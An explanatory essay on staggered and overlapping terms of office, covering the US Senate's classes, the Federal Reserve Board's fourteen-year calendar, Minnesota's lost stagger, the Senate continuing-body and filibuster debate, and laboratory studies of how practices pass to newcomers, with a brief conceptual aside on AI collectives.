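# Staggered terms and overlapping membership as devices for institutional continuity

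## What staggered terms are and how their calendars work

Staggered terms are terms of office that end on different dates, so that only some of a body's seats come open at a time. Concurrent terms all end on the same date. United States senators serve staggered six-year terms, and voters fill about a third of the hundred seats every two years. Members of the House of Representatives serve concurrent two-year terms. Company boards, city councils, central banks and electoral commissions often stagger their members' terms as well. Michael (2019), in *How the Minnesota Senate Lost Its Stagger*, counts 27 American states that stagger four-year terms for their state senators and 11 that have four-year terms without staggering. In the other 12, senators serve two-year terms and the choice of whether to stagger does not arise.

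Advocates of staggered terms usually argue that they give a body continuity. Continuity can mean several things, and staggering secures some of them much better than others.

Seats whose terms end together form a class. The US Senate has three classes of 33 or 34 seats. The Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has seven seats with fourteen-year terms, and each seat is its own class. Overlap is the share of a body's members at one date who are still members at a later date. Across a single Senate election, it is at least about two thirds, leaving aside deaths and resignations, and higher if some of the senators on the ballot win again. A chamber with concurrent terms can also have high overlap. If voters return 80 per cent of its members, its overlap is 80 per cent. But its calendar guarantees no minimum overlap, because voters can replace every member at a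 single election.

The appointer is whoever decides who fills a seat, which may be a president, an electorate or a company. *Staggered Political Institutions* (Willumsen and Goetz, 2015) defines staggering broadly enough to cover all of these. Under its definition, an institution is staggered if its members' terms do not coincide and partial renewal is the norm, so that two or more classes of members serve together with different amounts of time left. The members may be elected or appointed. The institution may be majoritarian, like an upper chamber of parliament, or non-majoritarian, the political scientists' term for bodies such as central banks that are somewhat insulated from elections. These distinctions matter because an elected member who hopes to return and an appointed member who cannot return have very different reasons to care when a term ends.

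### Four things that can continue

Legal identity is the simplest kind of continuity. The law treats a continuing body as the same body before and after its members change. The Heritage Foundation's guide to the US Constitution describes the Senate in this way and contrasts it with the House, which is a new House every two years. Staggering may support such a claim, but a body can have legal identity without it. A company, for example, remains the same company with the same debts after its shareholders replace the entire board. It is also not obvious that the founders wanted a continuing Senate. Wirls, in *Staggered Terms for the US Senate*, interprets staggered elections as a form of rotation, meant to keep power from accumulating in the institution.

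Much of what a working body does rests on conventions, which members follow because the others do, and newcomers have to learn them from somebody. The ACE Project, an online reference on running elections, reports that staggered terms greatly help electoral commissions keep their experience and hand over leadership smoothly. It also describes a substitute for commissions whose members all leave together, which is to time the change for about midway between two elections. The old members can then finish reporting on the last election, and the new members have time to learn the job before the next. Written records also preserve some of a body's practices and knowledge.

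In *Information, Institutions, and Constitutional Arrangements*, Muthoo and Shepsle (2006) present a formal model of a legislature that lasts forever while its members come and go. In one version, every legislator knows everything that earlier legislators did. In the other, legislators know what happened in the previous period, but every past action is eventually forgotten. Both versions always have at least one member who served in the previous period, so overlapping membership does not by itself guarantee a long memory. Muthoo and Shepsle cite the constitutional rule that each house of Congress keep a journal as an example of a founding choice about what later members will know.

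Some promises also need to outlast the terms of the people who made them. A central bank may announce that it will hold inflation down for years, or two legislators may agree that one district gets the money now and the other gets it next time. Whether such promises are kept depends on whether later members have reason to keep them, and a newcomer may know about a bargain and still see no reason to honour it.

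The fourth thing is policy, which is what most people have in mind when they call a body stable. Willumsen and Goetz found that the little existing scholarship tended to connect staggering with long time horizons and stable policy, and they doubted the connection. An elected chamber with three classes has three electoral cycles, while a chamber with concurrent terms has one. The two then led a study of the upper chambers of Australia, France, Germany and Japan, summarised in *Staggered membership renewal and differential time horizons in second chambers*, from Germany's public research funder, the DFG. The old argument for staggering, which goes back at least to the debates over ratifying the US Constitution, held that members with years left to serve would have no interest in electioneering and would restrain the colleagues who did. The researchers measured how active members were as elections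 approached and found that they became busier before their colleagues' elections as well as their own. Staggering had either no effect or the opposite of the intended one.

That result deserves some weight, but it concerns only parliamentary activity in elected chambers, where members share their party's electoral fortunes. It does not measure whether experience passed from old members to new ones, and it has little bearing on a central banker who may not serve a second full term.

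An institution can easily lose one of the four kinds of continuity while keeping the other three. Suppose a board of seven decides its main question by four votes to three, then one of the four leaves and the successor votes the other way. The board's policy reverses, even though the board is legally the same, six of its seven members know how everything works, and all its conventions are intact.

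The same separations apply to groups of AI systems. A model version is one trained set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Many agents can run the same version at once. Each running copy is an instance, with its own instructions and its own memory (the stored information it carries from one task to the next). An AI collective is several AI agents that work or decide together over time. A human member who leaves a board takes both judgment and memories with them. In an AI collective, an operator can separate the two by giving the old memory to a new model version, or by starting a fresh instance of the old version with no memory. Correlation, the degree to which members' judgments or errors go together, ranges from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical) and matters here because instances of one version share all their weights.

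### Setting up the calendar

The first members of a new body all take office together, so if they all served full terms, they would all leave together too. Founders avoid this by giving the first members terms of unequal length. Muthoo and Shepsle's model uses the smallest possible case, two legislators with two-period terms. At the founding, a lottery gives one of them a full term and the other a single period. From then on, one of the two seats is up for election at the end of every period, and each winner serves a full term.

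The US Senate did the same thing with three classes, whose first members drew lots for terms of two, four and six years. The length of the term has to suit the number of classes and the interval between elections. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Senatorial Classes and Vacancies Clause*, most delegates to the Constitutional Convention seemed to favour seven years until Hugh Williamson of North Carolina proposed six as easier to rotate. Six years, unlike seven, can be divided evenly into two-year intervals, one for each class.

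In Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act, Congress let the president set the term lengths of the first successors on the Federal Reserve Board, provided that no term exceeded fourteen years and no more than one expired in any two-year period. With seven seats, first terms of two, four, six, eight, ten, twelve and fourteen years meet that condition. Each later term runs for fourteen years from the expiry of the predecessor's term.

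That last detail preserves the spacing between terms. Each term starts when the previous one expires, regardless of who held the seat or how long the Senate took to confirm the next person. According to the Federal Reserve, every term ends on its statutory date, no matter when the member took the oath. A governor who arrives a year late serves thirteen years. If terms ran from the oath instead, every delay would permanently push back that seat's expiry, and the spacing would gradually become less regular as appointments were made.

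A staggered calendar also needs a rule for restarting after an election that fills every seat at once. Minnesota's first constitution, of 1857, gave senators two-year terms and staggered them by district number. At the first election, odd-numbered districts chose senators for one year and even-numbered districts for two. Every redrawing of the district boundaries put the whole Senate on the ballot, so the terms had to be split again each time. The drafters did not clearly say so, but for two decades officials used common sense and applied the odd-even rule after each redistricting. Then an amendment of 1877 doubled the terms and made the wording even less clear.

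In 1883, after another redistricting, the state senate asked the attorney general, W. J. Hahn, whether senators from odd-numbered districts had terms of two years or four. The senator who sponsored the question represented one of those districts. Within six days, Hahn answered that all of them had four years. According to Michael, Hahn's reading was probably wrong, but staggering stopped, and in 1948 the state's supreme court declined to restore it with an election less than three weeks away. Staggering ended because the text did not say what to do when every seat came open together, although nobody had campaigned to abolish it.

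### When a member leaves early

The founders of a staggered body have to decide in advance how long a successor serves when a member dies or resigns. The successor can serve the rest of the departed member's term, called the unexpired term, or start a new full term.

The unexpired-term rule keeps a seat's terms on schedule when a member leaves early, as one seat on the Federal Reserve Board shows. Adriana Kugler resigned from it in August 2025, though her term was due to end in January 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Stephen I. Miran sworn in as a member of the Board* (2025), Miran took the oath on 16 September 2025 for the rest of that term, which ended on 31 January 2026. No successor was ready by then, so he stayed until 21 May, because the Act lets members remain until a successor qualifies. Kevin Warsh took the oath the next day. According to the Federal Reserve's *Kevin Warsh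 takes oath of office as chairman* (2026), his term ends on 31 January 2040, exactly fourteen years after the previous term expired, even though three people had held the seat within a year.

This rule occasionally produces a very short term. To make such terms worth taking, the law allows a governor who has completed somebody else's term to be appointed to a full one, though nobody who has served a full fourteen-year term may be reappointed. Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next* notes, for example, that the Senate confirmed Lisa Cook in 2022 for an unexpired term and in 2023 for a full term that lasts until 2038. In principle, a governor could serve almost 28 years by inheriting a nearly new term and then serving a full one.

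Electoral commissions use both rules. The ACE Project reports that in Senegal, Guinea and Guam, a replacement serves only to the end of the predecessor's term. In South Africa, every new commissioner gets a full seven years. The South African rule is simpler and gives each commissioner the same security of tenure, but an early departure shifts the seat's later expiry dates.

For example, suppose a body has seven seats with fourteen-year terms, one expiring every two years from 2028 to 2040. In 2027 the member whose term runs to 2034 resigns, and the successor gets a full fourteen-year term, to 2041. Now no seat opens between 2032 and 2036, and two open within a year of each other, in 2040 and 2041. After enough resignations like this, the expiry dates are effectively random, and the share of seats an appointer fills depends on luck. With the even calendar, a president who serves eight years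 fills four of the seven seats by expiry. If each seat's expiry date falls at random within the fourteen-year cycle, the president still fills four on average, but has a 36 per cent chance of filling five or more.

### How much of the body remains

Suppose a body has N seats and terms of T years, with expiries evenly spaced. One seat opens every T/N years, which for the Federal Reserve Board is 14/7, or every two years. Suppose also, for the moment, that nobody leaves early and nobody serves twice. On any date the members' remaining terms are spread evenly between zero and T. After t years, everyone who had less than t years left has gone, and those people were a share t/T of the body. Hence

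overlap after t years = 1 − t/T

for any t up to T, and zero after that. With fourteen-year terms, overlap after eight years is 1 − 8/14, or 43 per cent: three members of seven. In practice it falls in steps, by one seat at each expiry, and the formula draws a straight line through the steps.

The number of classes determines the size of each step. The table shows the minimum overlap the calendar allows across one scheduled change, again assuming no early departures.

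| Body | Term | Seats opening at each change | Lowest overlap across one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-seat model legislature | 2 periods | 1 of 2, every period | 50% |
| Minnesota Senate under its 1857 rules | 2 years | about half, every year | about 50% |
| US Senate | 6 years | 33 or 34 of 100, every 2 years | 66% |
| Federal Reserve Board | 14 years | 1 of 7, every 2 years | 86% |
| Nine-seat court | 18 years | 1 of 9, every 2 years | 89% |

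Staggering does not lower turnover, though longer terms do. If a body has concurrent fourteen-year terms, the chance that no changeover falls within eight years of a random date is 1 − 8/14, again 43 per cent. Its average overlap after eight years is therefore the same 43 per cent, but in each case either every member remains or, more often, every member has gone. Staggering spreads a given amount of turnover evenly, so the body never has a year in which everyone is new.

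Early departures bring the figure down. Let members leave early at a yearly rate h, the same for every member at every moment. The chance that a given member has not left early by year t is then e^(−ht), where e is the constant 2.718. Both conditions have to hold for a member to be still there, so the two shares multiply:

overlap after t years ≈ (1 − t/T)e^(−ht)

If h = 0.1, roughly one member in ten resigns each year. Then e^(−0.8) is 0.45, and overlap after eight years drops from 43 per cent to 19, or between one and two members of seven. At this rate resignations reduce overlap about as much as the calendar does, since either alone would leave a little under half the members in place. The length of a fourteen-year term is therefore a poor guide to continuity when many members resign early.

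Reappointment increases overlap. In a body with T-year terms, if a share r of the members whose terms run out are reappointed and nobody leaves early, overlap after t years is 1 − (1 − r)t/T. If voters return 80 per cent of the senators whose terms end, the Senate will still have 93 per cent of its members after one election. Bodies that allow reappointment therefore tend to keep more of their members, but they also give each member a reason to please the appointer as the term nears its end.

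### How long one appointer needs for a majority

The share t/T in the overlap formula is also the share of seats that a single appointer has filled after t years, so staggering affects the appointer's power as well as continuity. The Federal Reserve says its long, staggered terms are meant to insulate the Board from day-to-day political pressure, and the calendar shows how much they do.

When the number of seats, N, is odd, a majority is (N + 1)/2 seats. An appointer who waits w years for the first expiry reaches a majority after w + ((N + 1)/2 − 1) × T/N years. On the Federal Reserve Board, terms expire on 31 January of even-numbered years, and presidents take office on 20 January of odd-numbered ones, so w is about one year and the fourth seat opens after 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 years. A president inaugurated in January 2029 and re-elected once would fill the seats that expire in 2030, 2032, 2034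 and 2036, and would leave in January 2037. Those appointees would hold a bare majority, four of seven seats, for at most the last year of the second term, and for less if confirmation was slow.

Nine seats with eighteen-year terms, the pattern in the best-known proposals for the US Supreme Court, also produce one opening every two years. A two-term president again fills four seats, but a majority now requires five. In general, an appointer who serves A years fills about A/T of a body whose terms last T years, so T must be longer than roughly 2A to prevent one person from appointing a majority. For a president limited to eight years, that means terms of more than sixteen years, so eighteen is long enough but fourteen is not. However, a party that holds the White House for twelve years fills six seats through expired terms under either scheme.

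These calculations have the same weakness as the overlap formula. With h = 0.1, a new president can expect to have filled four seats on the seven-seat board after about four and a half years, well within a re-elected president's time in office. On the nine-seat body, the expected number reaches five after about five years and is between six and seven after eight. Resignations are also unlikely to be neutral, because a member who can choose when to leave can choose which president names the successor. By waiting for a friendly president, the member gives that president a seat that the calendar would have given to someone else. An unexpired-term rule limits this gain to the time left before the seat's fixed date.

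Staggered terms also depend on the appointer having to wait for seats to open. Under a for-cause removal rule, the appointer may dismiss a member only for stated reasons, such as neglect or misconduct. The Federal Reserve Act, for example, lets governors serve out their fourteen-year terms unless the president removes them "for cause". Without such protection, the length of the term hardly matters, since a president who can dismiss members at will could fill a majority of the seats in the first month. With it, sitting members gain a degree of entrenchment, which is the protection of members or their policies against those entitled to replace them. This may frustrate voters who elected a president to change the central bank's course and find seven years a long time to wait.

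Control can change hands suddenly even when everyone respects the calendar. If a faction holds M seats, a majority requires m, and d seats open at the next change, the faction is sure of keeping control only if M − d is at least m. On a seven-seat board that replaces one member at a time, a majority of five is safe through one expiry, but a majority of four can be lost at the next one, even though 86 per cent of the members remain. A secure majority is harder to achieve in the Senate because its classes are larger. When 33 seats are up, a party needs 84 of the hundred to be certain of still having 51 after the vote. No party in the modern Senate has come close to 84, so control is in principle open at every election, even though two thirds of the senators are not on the ballot.

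Staggering can bring a change of control forward. In 2018 Minnesota's Republicans held the state senate by one vote. Senators there serve concurrent four-year terms, none of which ended that year, and the only seat on the ballot was a chance vacancy in a Republican-leaning district. The Democrats won the state house, but the Republicans kept their senate majority, and the governor complained that senators who had not faced the voters were blocking his programme. Had the state kept its old staggered calendar, half the senate would have been up for election, and Michael thinks the majority would probably have fallen. With staggered four-year terms, voters would still have needed four years to replace the whole senate, over two election days instead of one, but their first chance to replace enough senators to change control would have come after two years instead of four.

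## The Senate's three classes and the claim that the Senate never ends

The Americans who wrote the first state constitutions would have been familiar with the idea that staggering can bring change sooner. They called the device rotation. In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), the English political writer James Harrington designed an imaginary republic with a senate of 300 members. Senators serve for three years, a hundred leave each year, and anyone who leaves must stay out for as long as they served. Two thirds of the senators remain after each annual change, the same share as in the US Senate. But Harrington wanted many people to hold office, so none of the original 300 is left after three years.

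Several states adopted classes after independence, though not all of them kept the ban on returning to office. According to the U.S. Senate's *Two Senators per State*, Delaware elected a third of its nine senators each year, while the upper houses of Virginia and New York had four classes and yearly elections. Pennsylvania had no upper house, but its 1776 constitution divided the executive council into three classes. The drafters expected this rule to provide both turnover and continuity. It would train more men in public business and prevent "an inconvenient aristocracy", and every year some councillors would know what the council had done in the years before.

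### Rotation or stability

The delegates to the Constitutional Convention discussed classes together with the length of senators' terms. By 13 June 1787 they had provisionally settled on seven years. On 25 June Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts suggested four years, with a quarter of the senators leaving annually. Edmund Randolph of Virginia defended seven years but also wanted senators to leave in fixed proportions. The next day Gorham moved for six years, with a third leaving every second year. The delegates first rejected a nine-year term with three classes, which James Madison favoured, and then adopted Gorham's plan by seven states to four.

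According to the Heritage Foundation, the first senators divided themselves into three geographically balanced groups on 13 May 1789, with no two senators from the same state in one group. The Senate's secretary was to roll up three numbered slips of paper and put them in a box, and one senator from each group drew a slip. The U.S. Senate's *Formative Years of the Senate* dates the class assignments to 15 May. Because the senators formed the groups before the draw, nobody could arrange for a group of allies to get the six-year terms.

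Wirls argues that the Senate's three classes were meant to offset its long terms, and he thinks later readers have largely misunderstood this. They usually treat staggering, six-year terms and election by state legislatures as a single package meant to insulate the Senate from the public. In the states, rotation meant democratic turnover. At the Convention, staggering helped win over delegates who feared an insulated Senate and might otherwise have blocked a long term. During ratification, defenders of the Constitution pointed to rotation when critics warned of a Senate aristocracy. Wirls finds it ironic that a form of rotation later became the main evidence that the Senate is permanent.

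Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice and an influential early commentator on the Constitution, gave more weight to stability. He thought gradual change would protect the Senate from a rapid turnover of ideas and let it provide leadership after major elections. But he also thought rotation would stop senators from combining permanently for "sinister purposes", which is much closer to Wirls's reading.

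The Convention's record mostly supports Wirls. When Madison spoke of giving the government stability, he was arguing for a longer term, and a long term does not require classes. Maryland's senate, which he and Randolph held up as a model, had five-year terms that all ended together. But both men wanted a Senate strong enough to resist the House, and both supported staggering. The votes don't show whether they offered it as a concession or saw some use in it themselves.

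Much of the disagreement depends on what one compares the Senate with. It is more exposed to elections than a chamber with concurrent six-year terms, and less exposed than one with concurrent two-year terms, like the House. The delegates were already leaning towards a long term when they considered the classes, so the first comparison is closer to the choice they faced.

### What one class changed in 2026

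On 3 November 2026, 35 of the Senate's 100 seats were up for election. These were the 33 seats of the second class and one each in Florida and Ohio, where voters chose senators in special elections to serve out unexpired terms. Fifteen states had no Senate election.

Republicans held 53 seats before the election and the Democratic caucus held 47, according to *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026). The Democrats needed a net gain of four for a majority. They gained nine, in Alaska, North Carolina, Maine, Ohio, Texas, Iowa, Kansas, South Carolina and Mississippi, according to *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026). The Associated Press called the last of these races, Alaska's, two weeks after election day. That brought the caucus to 56, including two senators who do not belong to the party, according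 to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026).

CBS News' *Meet the 19 new senators set to be sworn in for the 120th Congress* implies that about 81 of the hundred senators will carry over when the new Congress begins in January 2027. That is well above the minimum of roughly two-thirds set by staggered terms, yet control will still have changed hands by a wide margin.

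The result also depended on which seats were up for election. Republicans defended 22 of the 35 and lost nine. Among the 65 seats not on the ballot, the Democratic caucus already led 34 to 31. A party's risk in any year therefore depends partly on how well it did in that class six years earlier, and voters who want to change the Senate are limited to whichever class is up.

### The Senate that never ends

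James Buchanan, then a Democratic senator and later president, made the classic case in 1841 that the Senate never ends. "There could be no new Senate," he told his colleagues, because this was the same body that had first assembled in 1789. He was objecting to the new Whig majority's plan to dismiss the printers whom the outgoing Democratic majority had chosen, but the Whigs dismissed them anyway.

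The claim that the Senate is a continuing body rests on its three classes. When one class's terms end, two thirds of the senators are still in office. The Constitution sets the quorum, the number needed to do business, at a majority, so the remaining 66 or 67 can act without waiting for newcomers. On this view, the Senate always has a quorum and therefore never ends, so its rules stay in force without being readopted. In the House, by contrast, all members' terms end at once, and each new House chooses a Speaker and adopts rules.

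The quorum step works for three equal classes, but it makes a body's survival depend on how its seats happen to be divided. Minnesota's early senate, described by Michael, had 37 members in two classes, 19 from odd-numbered districts and 18 from even-numbered ones. A quorum was a majority, or 19. When the terms from even-numbered districts ended, the remaining 19 senators could form a quorum, but when the terms from odd-numbered districts ended, the remaining 18 could not. It would be strange to conclude that the senate's rules stayed in force only in alternate years.

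The Supreme Court endorsed the continuing-body idea in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). Mally Daugherty, a banker, had refused to testify before a Senate committee investigating the conduct of his brother Harry, a former attorney general. The Congress that ordered the inquiry had ended by the time the Court decided the case, so Mally's lawyers could argue that nothing was left to decide. The Court replied that the Senate is a continuing body, two thirds of whose members always carry over into the next Congress, and that it could resume the inquiry.

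*Burying the "Continuing Body" Theory of the Senate* (Bruhl, 2010) shows the practical difference by contrasting *McGrain* with a dispute over subpoenas that the House had issued to presidential advisers. A federal appeals court suggested that those subpoenas would expire with the House that issued them. But keeping an inquiry alive is a modest consequence, and the Court in *McGrain* did not have to decide whether past senators can limit what a majority of today's senators may do.

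### Does overlap make old rules binding?

That question matters because of the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators prevent a vote by prolonging debate. Bruhl explains how the rules protect it. Ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes. A simple majority can amend the Senate's rules, but opponents can filibuster the amendment, and ending that debate takes two thirds of the senators present and voting. Under Senate Rule V, whose relevant part dates from 1959, the rules also continue from one Congress to the next unless the Senate changes them as the rules provide.

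With all 100 senators voting, two thirds is 67. Under the rules as Bruhl described them, a caucus of 56, like the Democrats' in 2027, would be four votes short of ending debate on a bill and eleven short of ending debate on a rules change. The House does not bind its successors in this way. Defenders of Rule V answer the charge of entrenchment by saying that there has only ever been one Senate, so it has no successors.

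Bruhl accepts that people can sensibly speak of a body lasting through changes of membership. But he objects that describing the Senate this way, because its members' terms overlap, does not explain why a Senate rule should escape the usual principle that today's majority may undo what an earlier majority did. He concludes that most attempts to justify the Senate's practice from its structure fail.

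Even if the Senate is a single continuing body, it can reverse its own decisions. A club that has existed for two centuries can still change its first rulebook, and a company board can usually revise its earlier decisions by majority vote. Continuity answers the complaint that one Senate is binding another, but it does not explain why the Senate should need 67 votes to alter a rule that an ordinary majority could have adopted.

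Overlap also does not show that the members agreed to the rules. Two thirds of senators carry over at each election, but some of them may have always opposed the rules, and after six years every senator has faced a new election or left. A long chain of overlapping memberships can connect two Senates that have no member in common. If continuity depended on overlap, a House in which 90 per cent of members won re-election would have a better claim to be a continuing body than a Senate that kept 81 per cent of its members.

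In *Filibuster reform made simple*, an essay written around the start of a new Congress in January 2013, the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar answers "yes and no" to whether the Senate is a continuing body, because its own practice is mixed. Harry Reid remained majority leader and Patrick Leahy remained president pro tempore, the senator who presides in the vice president's absence, without any new vote. But bills that had passed only the Senate died when the old Congress ended, including about $60 billion in relief after Superstorm Sandy, which the new Senate had to pass again.

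*The Radical Implications of Rejecting the Senate's Continuity* (2011), a post on the legal blog Point of Order, makes a serious reply to Bruhl. It points out that the Senate, unlike the House, has never let its rules lapse. A new House works under general parliamentary law until it adopts rules. If the Senate also ended every two years, senators would have spent more than two centuries assuming that they had rules and officers when, strictly speaking, they had neither. A later post, *Professor Bruhl and Senate Continuity* (2012), answers a letter in which legal scholars had treated the idea of one continuous Senate as far-fetched. It notes that Bruhl himself acknowledges how widely experts and the Supreme Court have accepted continuity.

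This reply supports a default under which the old rules apply until senators change them. Long practice is good evidence for that default, and so is convenience, since senators don't have to spend the first days of each Congress rewriting the rules. The reply gives much less support to the claim that a majority cannot change the rules. One can accept the default and still agree with Marziani (2010), who told the Senate's rules committee that a simple majority has the constitutional authority to end debate and vote on new rules at the start of a Congress. Amar (2014) goes further in a lecture printed in the *Duke Law Journal*, where he says he thinks a majority can end the filibuster on any day. If he is right, reformers do not need to prove that the Senate ends with each Congress.

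Later majorities have acted more or less as Amar recommends. In November 2013 Democratic senators voted to let a simple majority end debate on most nominations, and in April 2017 Republicans extended this to the Supreme Court. Both acted in the middle of a Congress, overturning a ruling from the presiding officer and leaving the written rule unchanged. The continuing-body theory may have made senators more reluctant to try this, but it did not stop a determined majority.

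### How classes affect what members do

Classes make it easier to study how the time left before an election affects senators, because senators who face election soon vote on the same bills in the same chamber as those who don't. But senators in different classes may also come from different places or have won under different political conditions, a problem that assigning senators to classes by lottery largely removes.

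*Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (2016), by the political scientist Rocío Titiunik, compares state senators randomly assigned two-year terms with those assigned four-year terms in Texas, Arkansas and Illinois. These senates have 31, 35 and 59 members, and every seat comes up for election after redistricting. To restore the staggering, officials or the senators themselves draw lots to decide who serves two years first and who serves four. Across the three states combined, senators with two-year terms abstained from more votes and introduced fewer bills, and they did not seem more responsive to their constituents. They also raised and spent more money on campaigns.

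The lottery makes this good evidence about the effects of the time before an election, though the chambers are small and the results differed between states. It is weaker evidence about staggering itself, because Titiunik did not compare staggered senates with unstaggered ones. A short-term senator may also have had less reason to invest in legislation than a US senator near the end of a six-year term, who has already had time to learn the job.

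The French Senate also allows a comparison within one chamber. It holds elections every three years, and a reform begun in 2003 moved it from nine-year terms with a third of the seats open at each election to six-year terms with half the seats open. It was one of the four upper chambers in Willumsen and Goetz's study, where members became busier before their colleagues' elections as well as their own. That is compatible with Titiunik's results, because a senator can be busy helping the party while missing votes or writing fewer bills.

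Minnesota shows what can happen when no senator is close to an election. Until 2016 the state's constitution required an election before an increase in legislators' pay could take effect. House members always had to face the voters first, but senators' terms all ended together, so they could avoid this by passing an increase in a session after which the Senate was not on the next ballot. Michael counts twelve pay increases in a little over a century, nine of them passed in such sessions. If half of all sessions were of that kind and timing made no difference, nine or more out of twelve would happen about 7 per cent of the time. This suggests that timing mattered, and it agrees with what Michael heard as a legislative analyst, but twelve cases are not many. Under staggered terms, about half the senators would have faced voters at the next election after almost every session.

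The loss of staggering also changed how Minnesota's senate responded to large swings in opinion. Michael defined a wave as a state house election in which at least an eighth of the seats changed party, and counted eight among the 34 elections from 1952 to 2018. The Senate was on the ballot for four of them. Over a long period, waves should affect the Senate about equally under either design, since staggering halves the number of seats a wave can reach but ensures that no wave misses the Senate entirely. The effect on control depends on the size of the majority. A narrow majority is easier to lose under staggering. Minnesota's Republicans probably would have lost theirs in 2018 if terms had been staggered, and Republicans in Washington did lose theirs in 2026.

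Staggered terms make a large majority safer. In 1978, Minnesota Republicans took 32 of the Democrats' 99 seats in the state house. The state Senate, which Democrats led by 48 to 19, was not on the ballot. With staggered terms, 24 Democratic senators would have been up for election, and Republicans would have had to beat 15 of them, or about 62 per cent, to win control. If every Senate seat had been up, Republicans could have won control by doing as well as they did in the house. In 2010 every Senate seat was up, and Republicans gained 16, turning a deficit of 21 to 46 into a majority of 37 to 30. Only nine of those gains came from even-numbered districts, the ones that would have voted that year under the old staggered calendar. Under that calendar, Democrats would have kept the Senate by 37 to 30.

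## How members who stay pass practices to newcomers

New senators who take their seats in January 2027 will join a large majority of colleagues who already know how the Senate works. The written rules leave out much of what the newcomers need to learn, such as whom to consult before offering an amendment and which favours people expect them to return. They will learn these things by watching, asking, and making mistakes that colleagues correct, and a few years later they will correct newer senators in the same way.

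In a group of four that replaces one member at a time, no original members are left after four replacements. But each newcomer joins three people who already follow the group's practices, so a practice can far outlast the people who started it. Newcomers can learn a mistake as easily as a sound habit. Since 1961, psychologists have studied which practices last by replacing the members of small laboratory groups one at a time. They call the period between two replacements a generation.

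### A planted exaggeration

A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to drift by a few centimetres. In 1936 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed that people who estimate this movement aloud tend to follow others who exaggerate it. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961) wanted to know how long an exaggeration would last after the people who introduced it had left.

In one condition of the experiment in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010), each three-member group began with two confederates, whom the experimenters had told to give inflated estimates. The confederates answered first. After thirty rounds, a new participant replaced one confederate, and after thirty more, another replaced the second. The experimenters kept replacing the longest-serving member until the group had gone through ten generations.

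The exaggeration remained detectable for about four or five generations after the last confederate left, according to *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008). In a group of three, no member in the third of those generations had ever sat with a confederate, so people were passing on an error they had picked up second-hand. But in every group the estimates eventually returned to the level of control groups without confederates.

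Some simple arithmetic shows why an error like this fades. Suppose a newcomer gives weight w to the two colleagues already in the room and the rest to their own eyes, and then sticks to the resulting estimate. If e is the amount by which a person exaggerates, the nth newcomer's exaggeration is

e(n) = w × [e(n − 1) + e(n − 2)] / 2

With w = 0.8, the exaggeration eventually shrinks by about 14 per cent at each replacement and halves roughly every five replacements. With w = 0.5, it halves in fewer than two. It lasts indefinitely only if w = 1, which would mean that newcomers ignored what they saw themselves. Overlap delays but does not prevent the loss of a practice that every newcomer has some reason to doubt.

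According to Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, Jacobs and Campbell concluded from this that any belief that lasts, even a superstition, must have some value of its own, because social influence alone could not hold out against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". The experiment gives limited support for such a broad claim, since the participants were strangers who met briefly and could each see the light for themselves. In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated it with instructions that stressed membership of an organisation, and Mesoudi and Whiten report that participants then passed on the exaggeration significantly more faithfully. Senates and central banks are probably closer to Zucker's version, because they have titles, oaths and long histories. The theoretical paper *Norm reinforcement, not conformity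 or environmental factors* finds that copying the majority cannot reliably preserve an arbitrary tradition when everyone shares a bias against it, but that a group can keep the tradition going if its members reinforce the norm.

Other arbitrary practices are useful because everybody follows them. Caldwell and Smith (2012), in *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties*, had groups communicate by drawing while new participants continually replaced the most experienced members. The drawings became simpler and turned into symbols that experienced members of other groups could not understand. Newcomers had to learn these symbols, and they did. A newcomer to Jacobs and Campbell's group lost nothing by giving an honest estimate, but a newcomer who invented a better symbol would have been misunderstood. Much of a legislature's routine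 is also arbitrary but useful because members share it, such as the day on which a committee meets.

### When newcomers can tell what works

The same process can preserve a practice for much longer if newcomers' own experience supports it. Karl Weick and David Gilfillan (1971) taught groups different strategies for the same task. Caldwell and Eve report that later members faithfully passed on an effective strategy for several generations but quickly abandoned a more complicated one. Emma Flynn (2008) found something similar in eight chains of five or six young children, in which each child learned from the previous one how to get a reward out of a box. The first demonstration included useless steps. According to Caldwell and Millen, these steps disappeared fairly quickly, and most chains ended with the most efficient method.

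In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues asked groups of four students to choose, by consensus, between anagrams on red cards and on blue cards. The researchers did not introduce a practice for the groups to pass on. Each student earned 10 cents for a red anagram and 25 cents for a blue one, but after a blue one the group had to sit through a time-out of one, two or three minutes. Every 12 minutes a new student replaced the one who had been there longest. Sessions ran for 10 to 15 generations, with six sessions for each length of time-out.

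The table shows what each student would earn in one generation by always choosing the same colour, based on an average of about one minute per anagram.

| Time-out after blue | Red only | Blue only | What the six groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.20 | $1.50 | Weak preference for blue, with much fluctuation |
| 2 minutes | $1.20 | $1.00 | General preference for red, but two groups later swung towards blue |
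| 3 minutes | $1.20 | $0.75 | Strong preference for red in all six by the fourth generation |

The groups generally moved towards the choice that paid more, most reliably when the difference in pay was large. With three-minute time-outs, one of the four founders was still present when the preference for red had become strong, so the founders may have worked out much of the answer themselves. But after all the founders had left, the groups mostly kept choosing red, despite a couple of temporary lapses.

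The members who stayed began instructing newcomers almost immediately and continued at a steady rate throughout the sessions. Most of the instruction was accurate, but about 10 per cent of the rules they gave newcomers in the two- and three-minute conditions were false, compared with 4 per cent in the one-minute condition. For example, some members overstated the length of the time-outs. Baum and colleagues suggest that people may have exaggerated to get newcomers to comply more quickly. These newcomers still learned the right choice, and their mistaken belief about the time-out would do no harm unless conditions changed. If the experimenters had abolished the time-out without telling the group, members who believed it lasted five minutes would have been slow to try blue again.

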